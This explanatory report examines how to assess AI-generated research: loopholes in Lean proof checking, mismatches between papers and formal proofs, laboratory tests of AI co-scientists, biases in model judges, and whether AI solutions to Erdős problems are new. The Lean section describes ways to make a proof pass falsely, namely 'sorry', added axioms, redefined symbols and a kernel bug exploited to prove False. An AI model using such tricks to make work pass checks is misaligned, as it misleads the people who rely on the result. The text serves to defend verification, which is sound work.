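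Lean code can compile without proving its main theorem. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof to work on the rest first, and Lean gives only a warning. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. For example, if the Riemann hypothesis is added as an axiom, a theorem that states it will compile with a one-line proof.

Lean's built-in command #print axioms lists everything a theorem assumes, including any use of "sorry". Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. Anything else on the list is an extra assumption that the author has to justify.

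A more subtle trick is to change the meaning of a term or symbol earlier in the code, so that the final statement looks familiar but means something else. One defence is to put the statement in a separate file that whoever writes the proof cannot change. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. A person still has to check that the statement is the right one.

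### Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

In Lean, a relatively small program called the kernel does the final check of a proof. A mistake in the kernel can let a false theorem pass, but a mistake elsewhere in Lean can't if the kernel works properly.

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves an even whole number and replaces an odd number N with 3N + 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. According to the conjecture, every starting number eventually leads to 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language.

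Lean's creator explained the mistake a week later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The bug involved a kind of definition in which a type of object refers to itself inside another type. Such a definition can have a parameter that its contents never use. While processing the definition, the kernel built a simplified version that left out the unused parameter, so it never checked the expression given for that parameter. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of "False", Lean's name for a contradiction. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" any statement, including the Collatz conjecture.

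Nobody could have made this mistake by accident in an ordinary proof, because Lean normally checks such expressions before they reach the kernel. An exploit needs code that skips this check and sends the definition directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the Lean developers had a fix an hour after his report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states that the exploit also worked against comparator.

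Nanoda did check the hidden expression that the kernel had skipped. But Kumar had used a week-old version of Nanoda, which wrongly accepted the expression because of a different bug that its developers had just fixed. An up-to-date version would have rejected the proof.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, was not impressed by this defence. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared the arrangement to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either.

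De Moura reported some evidence on the other side two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's remark may still hold for everyday use, because these mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from a proof that someone believed. But a second checker would have stopped an exploit that relied on any of them.

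However, the second checker has to be independent of the first. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied the relevant part of the kernel's design.

The developers have since added several defences. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more kernel errors found by AI testing. A month later, de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) introduced `lake check --paranoid`, a command that checks a project with the official kernel and four others.

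One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it will never accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but not mistakes in the software that turns its code into a running program. That software is unlikely to have the same bug for two different programming languages, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code with Lean, to prove that the translation follows the same method.

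Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight parallel processes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that con-leche was the checker people turned to when Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. A referee who read 1,000 lines a day would need more than 46 years to read that proof. But de Moura warns that the current way of running outside checkers will not scale to libraries of a billion lines, which some people are already planning.

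Exploits of this kind seem rare. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. A commenter on Computational Complexity's post made a similar point and thought a wrongly translated statement was the more likely problem. The evidence so far supports this. An assessor with limited time should therefore run the extra checkers, which takes little effort, and spend the rest reading the statement.

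### The written proof and the formal proof

Many AI-generated results now come as a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for a computer to check. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not necessarily confirm the paper it comes with.

They distinguish two tasks. In one, a person supplies a correct Lean statement and a written proof, and a model has to produce any Lean proof of that statement. In the other, the model has to translate the text faithfully, including each definition, lemma and step of the argument. Lean can confirm success only at the first task. If the written proof contains a mistake, a model that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it has to depart from that proof.

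For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1, so the statement is true. The fact that Lean accepts this proof doesn't make the original one correct.

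They then compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with the Lean code that accompanies it. One lemma in the paper is about undoing a certain kind of derivative. It bounds the result and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of the original function, F. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it requires the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

The difference comes from an infinite sum over waves in two dimensions. Both versions use one extra derivative of F to undo the derivative. The paper then uses three more to make the terms of the sum shrink like 1/r³, where r is a wave's frequency. That is fast enough for the sum to converge, because the number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute about 1/r². The Lean proof uses four instead of three, which makes the terms shrink faster than necessary.

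A second bound, on the effect of pressure, differs more. Unlike the paper's version, the Lean version depends on how sharply the fluid's velocity changes from place to place. It also uses a different argument and does not imply the paper's bound.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. If the statement is right and the code has passed the other checks, the formal theorem holds whatever the paper contains, so these mismatches don't cast doubt on the result. Lean checked a complete proof that used the weaker bounds, so the theorem doesn't need the stronger ones.

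The mismatches matter to people who want to build on the paper or learn from it. A mathematician who needs the lemma can rely on the version with m + 5 derivatives but has to check the one with m + 4 by hand. Someone who reads the paper to learn the method may be studying an argument that no one has checked. Bastounis and colleagues therefore want such papers to go through the same peer review as any others, and their examples justify this.

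Models can help with the comparison. When Bastounis and colleagues named the lemma and asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, it found the extra derivative in under three and a half minutes and gave the relevant lines of code. The three researchers still had to check its findings by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid this work, since someone would have to check the translation too.

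They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. No program can solve the halting problem in every case. But this kind of result is about the worst cases, and it doesn't show that a model will fail on an ordinary paper. The Navier–Stokes examples are better evidence of a practical problem, though there are only two.

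In paper 194, one of its October manuscripts, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra from 1960, with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic. Suppose the accompanying Lean code compiles, uses only the standard axioms and passes all the available checkers. How much of the paper can a reader rely on?

Buzzard looked up the main theorem in the code and found that it is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the full conjecture. He calls the result an impressive achievement in itself. The reader can therefore rely on Corollary 5.4, but for the full conjecture they need either a longer Lean proof or an expert to read the rest of the argument. A reader who wants to reuse the paper's method should also check the written proof of Corollary 5.4, because the Lean proof may have taken another route.

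## Checking a claim that only an experiment or a judge can settle

To find out whether a drug prevents scarring in the liver, someone has to grow cells, add the drug and measure the result, because no program can decide the question. This can take weeks, and the result may still mislead by chance. A search with an automatic checker can try thousands of candidates, but a laboratory may have the time and money for only five, so someone has to choose them before there is any evidence. People usually choose the ones that sound most plausible, and language models are very good at writing text that sounds plausible.

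### The AI co-scientist in the laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents that suggest hypotheses and experiments in response to a scientist's question. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the agents debate and develop their hypotheses, and the system ranks them in a tournament. A model compares two hypotheses at a time, and each win raises a hypothesis's rating, as in chess. The ranking is therefore based on a language model's comparisons, and a high rank is not evidence that a hypothesis is true.

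The laboratory test with the clearest comparison concerned liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked the co-scientist how epigenomic changes, which switch genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence, contribute to the disease. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein. Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, reviewed the literature and chose two others for comparison.

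The researchers tested drugs against all five on organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown from human stem cells. They added each drug together with TGFβ, a protein that triggers scarring. The cells that produce scar tissue glowed, so a microscope could measure the scarring and count the surviving cells at the same time.

| Target | Proposed by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-scientist | The drug blocked fibrosis without harming the cells |
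| BRD4 | Co-scientist | All three drugs blocked fibrosis without harming the cells |
| DNMT1 | Co-scientist | The drug did not reduce fibrosis and was toxic |
| EZH2 | Scientist | The drug did not reduce fibrosis |
| SMARCA2/4 | Scientist | The drug did not reduce fibrosis |

The evidence that the drugs work in this tissue is fairly good. Three BRD4 drugs had the same effect, so it probably isn't a quirk of one of them. Three other drugs already known to reduce fibrosis also worked, so the test can detect a real effect. Vorinostat, the drug against HDAC, is already approved as a cancer treatment. But the tests used organoids, not patients, and Guan and colleagues point out that many fibrosis drugs looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in clinical trials.

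The evidence that the co-scientist chooses better than a person is much weaker. If two of the five targets work and the co-scientist picks three at random, it gets both working ones 30% of the time. A laboratory would have to test about 80 targets from the co-scientist and 80 from people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 20%. The comparison also involved only one scientist, and people had already narrowed the question to epigenomic changes.

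In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on the co-scientist and on Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that tests on cells supported drug candidates for leukaemia and for an eye disease. Nature Asia adds that Robin's candidates would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Both papers recommend better access to negative results, which would also help readers judge how often such systems are right.

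### Predicting results that a laboratory already has

A quicker test is to ask a model about an experiment that someone has finished but not published. Google tried this with its AI co-scientist, asking how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes how the system arrived at a mechanism that had taken researchers about a decade to work out, although people dispute how much of the answer was already in print.

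*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) includes a more detailed case from the immunologist Derya Unutmaz. Years earlier, his team had briefly exposed T cells, a type of immune cell, to 2-DG, a compound that resembles glucose. Two weeks later, the cultures contained many more Th17 cells, which promote inflammation, and the team did not know why. 2-DG stops cells both from using glucose for energy and from attaching sugar chains to their proteins.

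Unutmaz gave GPT-5 Pro an unpublished figure from the experiment. After 17 minutes, the model returned several possible mechanisms. The first was that cells need these sugar chains to respond properly to IL-2, a signal that normally holds back Th17 cells. Unutmaz wrote that this explanation had not occurred to his group.

The model also proposed a good test. Mannose, another sugar, restores the sugar chains but not the energy supply, so it should reverse the effect only if the chains are the cause. The laboratory had already done this experiment, and mannose had reversed the effect. But the laboratory had described the experiment in a public preprint, a paper posted before peer review, and Unutmaz acknowledges that the model may have been exposed to the preprint.

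A second prediction did not have this problem. Unutmaz asked how earlier exposure to 2-DG would affect T cells engineered to attack lymphoma. The model predicted that the T cells would kill more cancer cells, which matched his unpublished results. This is only modest evidence, because there were three possible answers (more, fewer or the same), and a researcher is more likely to ask about an experiment that had an interesting result.

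The most original part of the explanation is still untested. The mannose experiment shows that sugar chains matter, but cells attach them to many proteins besides the IL-2 receptor. GPT-5 Pro suggested giving the cells extra IL-2, which should counteract the effect if its explanation is right. Unutmaz's laboratory had not done that experiment when it wrote the report.

Another case in the report shows how a model can look more useful when the person using it already knows the answer. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. He had recently found them, in work the model could not access. After five minutes, the model replied that there were none. Lupsasca then started again with an easier version of the equation, without the black hole, which the model solved. When he returned to the original equation,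 the model found the right symmetries in 18 minutes. Someone who did not know the answer might have believed the first reply and stopped there.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Many model ideas never reach a laboratory, and people judge them from written proposals. In a 2024 experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, researchers rated proposals from a model and from experts for new ways of prompting language models. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports that 104 researchers took part, with 49 proposals per condition. The proposals were edited into a common style, and the raters did not know who had written them. They rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts', and the feasibility ratings did not differ significantly.

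Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that experiment. Each received one idea at random, on a topic they knew, without being told its source. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had produced the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

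| Average score, 1–10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas fell by one to two points on every score, while the human ideas fell noticeably only on the overall score, by 0.6. The model's ideas fell by more on all four scores, and the difference was statistically significant each time. Afterwards the model's ideas ranked below the human ones, but with only 43 projects this could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the model's early lead disappeared, but not that its ideas were worse.

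The main reason seems to be that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Once they had results, reviewers could see that a method hardly beat a simple prompt, or that nobody had compared it with earlier work. Some of the model's proposals also included studies with native speakers or other experts. In six projects the researchers replaced these with automatic evaluation to save time and money, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

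More important for an assessor, the scores before and after the ideas were tested were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so choosing the ideas that most excited reviewers would not have been a good way to find the ones that worked.

The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, and its ideas were all about prompting. No one seems to have repeated it with newer models, but *IdeaTaste* (2026), a related study, found that model proposals scored 11 points below human papers overall. The gap in execution was 8 points for proposals that matched something people had worked on and 15 points for those that did not, which is a bad sign for unexpected ideas.

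Artiles and colleagues, who searched for research ideas that people are unlikely to reach, found more encouraging evidence. They ran 40 ideas through an automated system that carried out small experiments and wrote reports, and the ideas preferred beforehand were still preferred afterwards. But the system also pulled many of the ideas towards one familiar topic, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), so the reports reflect the system's tendencies as well as the original ideas.

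### What experts prefer

Expert ratings have a further weakness when the idea is unexpected. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own recent preprints. They collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended much more on how probable it seemed than on how novel it was (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.12). Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue a model's hypothesis regardless of how they rated it.

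These preferences make sense for someone who has to spend a year on the work, but they filter out ideas that most specialists wrongly consider hopeless. Most experts asked in early 2026 to rate a plan to disprove the unit distance conjecture would probably have given it a low chance of success, because they believed the conjecture.

Presentation can also affect experts' judgments. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared proposals from different systems and, when two systems had similar ratings, preferred the longer proposal 53% to 59% of the time. The effect is small, and a longer proposal may contain more useful detail, but a model can easily add length to a bad idea.

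### Language models as judges of ideas

Because experts' time is scarce, many research systems use a language model to judge ideas. Bao and colleagues tested three models against their expert ratings and found no correlation above 0.35, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The models scored nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the rating scale, while the experts gave weak hypotheses low scores.

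The models also rated hypotheses written by models as more novel than the papers' own hypotheses. DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the papers' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that model judges also preferred computer science research questions written by models to questions reconstructed from published papers. The comparison favoured the models because it set the best of five generated questions against one from the paper. But human experts preferred the questions from the papers, and found many of the generated ones too narrow or too close to a single source.

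Researchers disagree about whether models favour their own writing when they judge answers. A judge may instead choose its own wrong answer because it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The error is a problem for the person using the judge under either explanation. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two explanations by comparing how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often it prefers an equally inferior one from a similar model. It counts only the difference as bias towards the judge's own writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate that uncertainty about which answer is right accounts for about 90% of the preference that earlier studies had measured.

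Telling a model to be stricter can make it reject good proposals along with weak ones. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with the results removed, and asked whether the proposed experiments could properly test the hypothesis. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved on average 92% of the good proposals and 74% of the weak ones. With a strict prompt, they approved 20% of the weak proposals but only 36% of the good ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

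Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals and 100 of them are good. At these rates, a model judging them with the ordinary prompt approves 92 good proposals and 666 weak ones, so 12% of the approved proposals are good. With the strict prompt, it approves 36 good ones and about 180 weak ones, so 17% are good. Both are only slightly better than choosing at random, which would give 10%. The labels "good" and "weak" came from reviewers who had seen the full papers, including the results. When 12 experts judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, the models still approved 65% of those the experts considered unsound.

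Newer models seem to be better judges. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts rated 72 ideas without knowing which system had produced them. GPT-6 Astra's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.59 on average, while the experts' ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. The exception was soundness, where GPT-6 Astra did not match the experts and the experts agreed least with each other. A judge this good can replace some expert ratings, but it then has the same limitation as the experts, whose ratings in Si and colleagues' study were poor predictors of how an idea would turn out.

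### Tests on research the model has not seen

Another substitute for an experiment is to check whether a model can produce ideas published after its training data end. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) did this with 87 deep learning papers from May to September 2026. A model rarely reaches a particular paper's idea by itself, so they measured how much help it needs.

The model writes multiple-choice questions, such as which field the idea belongs to, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, with access to the paper, picks the right answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability p, the answer counts as −log₂ p bits of help, so one with a probability of 0.3 counts as 1.74 bits. If the help totals K bits, the first model would reach the idea with a probability of at least 2^(−K) by sampling its own answers from the probabilities it assigned.

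Claude Fable 5.1 needed the least help, a median of 69.9 bits. Choosing at random among three models lowered the median to 55.8 bits, which guarantees only that the chance of reaching the idea is at least about one in 6 × 10^16. The true chance could be much higher, because a model may reach it in many ways and the method counts only some of them. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they would make a discovery.

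This kind of test can also go wrong if a model has seen an early version of a paper, so Wen and colleagues removed papers that the models seemed to recognise from the title. Another model, GPT-5.5, decided whether an idea matched the paper, and it may have been too generous or too strict. Most importantly for unexpected solutions, the test gives credit only for ideas that people also had, so a model that proposed a better idea than the one in the paper would fail.

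### A procedure for testing hypotheses

None of these substitutes can show whether a hypothesis is true, so the assessor eventually needs an experiment. Suppose a laboratory wants an additive that keeps a vaccine stable at room temperature, and it has 20 candidates from a model.

The laboratory should first ask the model for a prediction that would fail if its explanation were wrong. "The vaccine will last longer" is a weak prediction, because an additive could do this in many ways. If the model claims that an additive works by stopping proteins from clumping, treated vials should contain fewer clumps, and a similar compound that doesn't prevent clumping should not help. The mannose experiment was similarly informative because the two explanations of 2-DG's effect predicted different results.

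Next, the laboratory should write down the test before running it. It might decide to store 12 vials per additive at 25°C and measure their strength after 30 days. Without a written plan, someone can look at the results for every day and report day 20 because the additive happened to do best then.

The test should include the best additive that the laboratory's own chemists can suggest, because otherwise a success shows only that the model can find something that works, which a chemist might have done as well. It should also include a dull alternative, such as a larger dose of the stabiliser already in the vaccine, so that the laboratory doesn't adopt an expensive compound that is no better than what it already has. A person may have to add the hypothesis that nothing will happen. Bao and colleagues found that authors proposed the absence of an expected effect in only 0.8% of papers, and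 that in 91% of those cases none of the models did.

Whoever measures the vials should see only code numbers, so that they can't favour a source they trust. The people or models that choose which proposals to test shouldn't know the sources either. Someone should first put the proposals into a common format, as in the 2024 experiment, because style and length can reveal the source or influence the rating.

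Finally, the laboratory has to count every candidate it tests. A useless additive will pass a test at the 5% level 5% of the time. If all 20 additives are useless, the laboratory should expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 false success, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the laboratory reported only the successful additive, readers couldn't tell the result from a real discovery. If it also measures five properties of each vaccine and accepts an improvement in any of them, it has 100 chances of a false success and should expect five.

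One remedy is to lower the significance level for each additive from 5% to 0.25% (5% divided by 20), which keeps the chance of any false success below 5%. But this also makes it easier to miss an additive that works. Repeating the test on the successes is often better. Suppose two of the 20 additives work, and the test detects a working additive 80% of the time. The first round then produces on average 1.6 real successes and 0.9 false ones, so 64% are real. A second round with fresh vials takes only two or three more tests and leaves about 1.3 real successes and 0.05 false ones, so 97% are real.

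Ideas that the laboratory discards without testing don't add to the count, because they had no chance to produce a false success. But if the laboratory first compared 1,000 ideas with old data and kept the best 20, it needs new data for the test, because many of the 20 may have looked good only by chance.

### More hypotheses than tests

Models do not make this procedure faster. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, notes that the co-scientist and Robin did in hours what would usually take a team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. But neither system makes cells grow faster or shortens a clinical trial. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes validation as the new bottleneck in science. A laboratory that can test 20 hypotheses a year gains little from having 400 instead of 40 unless it can tell which ones are worth testing. Expert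 ratings and model judges are still poor guides to that.

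## Whether the solution is new

A correct solution may already have been published in a paper the user hasn't read. People who work without AI run this risk too, but they can't have taken a proof from a paper they have never seen. A language model may have been trained on the paper, and neither the user nor the model's developer can easily find out whether the model drew on it.

### What the model may have read

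A model may arrive at a known result by recalling a proof from its training text, or by reconstructing one from a partial trace, such as lecture notes that mention the main step. It may also recombine familiar techniques into a new proof without drawing on the earlier one. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao, who describes these possibilities as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from the literature. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to real research. Adamczewski and Bloom add that it can be hard to tell where a given solution lies, because even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method.

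Asking the model whether a solution was in its training data doesn't settle whether the solution is new. Training adjusts the same parameters for every text and keeps no record of which text caused which adjustment. The model generates a plausible reply, as it would to any other question.

The log of a run is better evidence, but it shows only what the model looked up during that run. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved three Erdős problems that turned out to have published solutions. Feng and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that Aletheia had copied those solutions during the run. But they could not rule out that it had learned them in pretraining, perhaps through some other text, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

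Agents can solve many more problems when they have web access. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave seven agents 40 mathematical problems that people or AI systems had recently solved. Without search tools, no agent solved more than seven. With the live web, the best agent solved 27. Of the 181 successes with web access, 167 came from attempts in which the agent had fetched a published solution. No agent solved Erdős problem 152 in 28 attempts without the live web. With it, 11 of 14 attempts succeeded, each after the agent had opened the problem's web page or discussion thread, which links to a proof.

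An assessor should find out when the model's training text ends and whether the model could search the web. If someone first published the result after that date and the model had no web access, the model probably found it independently.

### Rediscovered Erdős problems

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem, and it pointed him to a paper that had already solved it. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. OpenAI employees claimed on social media that GPT-5 had solved several of these problems. heise's *Creative solution* reports that Tao and Thomas Bloom corrected them, pointing out that the model had found proofs that were already published.

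The confusion came partly from the word "open", which on Bloom's website roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one. Finding ten forgotten solutions was useful, and the announcements would have caused no embarrassment if they had described it that way.

Two months later, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 to prove Erdős problem 333, a statement about sums of sets of whole numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that Barreto posted the proof on Christmas morning and wrote that he believed it was the first time a model had solved an Erdős problem by itself before any person had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto said this was the second time he had made such a mistake, and asked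 the site's members to search the literature more thoroughly.

The Google DeepMind team had run Aletheia in early December, and it found a reference showing that problem 333 was already solved. A person who saw only the other system's proof could easily have taken it for a discovery.

Aletheia found a simple counterexample to Problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof system called Aristotle, later found the same one. Someone noticed only afterwards that the problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a search of research journals would not have found it.

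Feng and colleagues point out that this kind of duplication is very unusual when people publish mathematics. They think it happens often with AI because many of these solutions are so simple that they would have attracted no attention if a person had found them. The solution to Problem 1089, for example, follows from a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering a question from Erdős. Feng and colleagues consider it very plausible that people also found the remaining solutions years ago but didn't think them worth publishing.

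In a study of 700 problems, checking whether solutions already existed and whether they answered the intended question took longer than anything else. The mathematics stayed the same, but the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five by the time the paper was posted, and Quanta Magazine later put it at four.

### How many solutions still look new

Tao started a public wiki to keep track of AI's contributions to Erdős problems. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, counted its entries up to 30 June 2026, after which the wiki stopped updating. Where people had played no significant part in the solution, the entries divide as follows:

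| Comparable work in the literature | Problems |
|---|---|
| None found so far | 57 |
| Found after the model's solution | 24 |
| Known before the model's solution | 37 |

Leaving out the last group, nobody knew of comparable work on about 81 problems when the model produced its solutions. Someone later found such work for 24 of them, or 30%. That is a reasonable starting estimate of the risk that an apparently new solution to a problem of this kind is not new, but it is probably too low, because people may still find earlier work on some of the other 57.

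The count has other weaknesses. Some problems appear in more than one group, and the wiki includes partial, incorrect and unverified solutions. "Comparable" work can mean a similar result rather than an identical one. Jiang and colleagues stress that the wiki doesn't record how many problems people tried, so the table can't show how often models succeed.

The risk also depends on the problem. An obscure question with a two-page answer is much more likely to have a forgotten solution than the unit distance problem, which specialists had followed for 80 years. If anyone had published a disproof, one of them would almost certainly have heard of it.

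Even a solution in the first row may contain little that is new, because a new theorem can be proved with mostly existing methods. Barreto and Price's next success was problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. But Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier ones by people. He and his co-authors think that the solutions to problems 401, 728 and 729 were inspired by the work of the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

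### Reuse in research proposals

A proposal for an experiment is harder to trace than a theorem, because two descriptions of the same method may share few words. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by models, assume that each had copied something, and look for the source.

Thirty-six of the 50 documents were new proposals on topics the experts knew well. Gupta and Pruthi generated these with the system from Chenglei Si's 2024 experiment, in which researchers rated a model's ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas. Another four documents were examples that Si and his colleagues had published, and ten were papers by a system called The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that the document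 took much of its method from two or three papers without credit.

Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5. The authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 24% of the documents. The figure was 36% when it included cases in which the authors could not be reached.

One of the four published examples proposed a way to measure how uncertain a model is about its answer. Its "resonance graph" corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" in an earlier paper, and every other part of its method also had a counterpart there. The earlier paper's authors agreed that the two methods were the same. The raters in the 2024 experiment hadn't noticed this, which suggests that some of the novelty they saw was unfamiliar vocabulary.

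The experts probably missed some sources, since they had limited time. But they were also told to look for copying, which may have led them to see it where there was none. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more. The experts didn't examine any proposals written by people, so the study shows that reuse was common in these documents, but not that models reuse work more than researchers do. The proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models may do better or worse.

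Automatic checks did badly. The proposal system included one, in which a model searched for similar papers and compared them with each proposal, but it rejected only about 1% of the proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested such checks on proposals that GPT-4o had deliberately copied from known papers. When given the source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When the models had to find the source through a search engine for papers, the rates fell to 51% and 69% respectively. The difficult step is finding the source, after which comparing it with the proposal is fairly easy. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies it received.

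It is harder to judge whether the AI co-scientist's explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria was new. The biologists who set the problem had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Their unpublished finding was that the tails can come from viruses that infect other species, which lets the DNA enter new hosts. Critics say that the 2023 paper gave the system a starting point and left only a short step to the finding. José Penadés, who led the biologists, agreed that the parts were all in print but credited the system with putting them together. Both views can be right, because the hypothesis did recombine published work, but the biologists' own slow progress suggests that the last step was less obvious than it looks now.

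### Measures of novelty

Since searching by hand is slow, researchers have tried to measure novelty automatically. One method checks how much of a text can be pieced together from phrases on the web. It catches copied sentences but would miss a copied idea in new words, such as the "resonance graph", because the wording doesn't overlap with the source. It can also give nonsense a high novelty score, because the same nonsense is unlikely to appear on the web.

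Another method uses a program to turn each solution into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A solution's novelty is the distance between its embedding and the nearest one from an earlier solution. This method handles changes of wording better, but a single number doesn't show what is different. *GENIE* (2026) found that such overall scores often respond to vocabulary or to properties unrelated to novelty.

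*GENIE* instead measures each feature of a text separately. For stories, it uses questions about features such as plot and setting, and compares the answers with those for a chosen collection of other stories. Suppose the collection has 100 stories, and a new story has the same plot as all of them. Its setting is the same as in ten of them and entirely unlike the setting in the other 90. The plot scores 0 and the setting 0.9. An average of 0.45 would hide that only the setting is unusual.

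The same approach would suit proofs, although *GENIE* tested it only on stories. For Erdős problem 1196, Erdős had predicted the answer and the use of random chains was old, but the weights on the divisors were new. Reporting these separately tells readers much more than calling the proof "novel".

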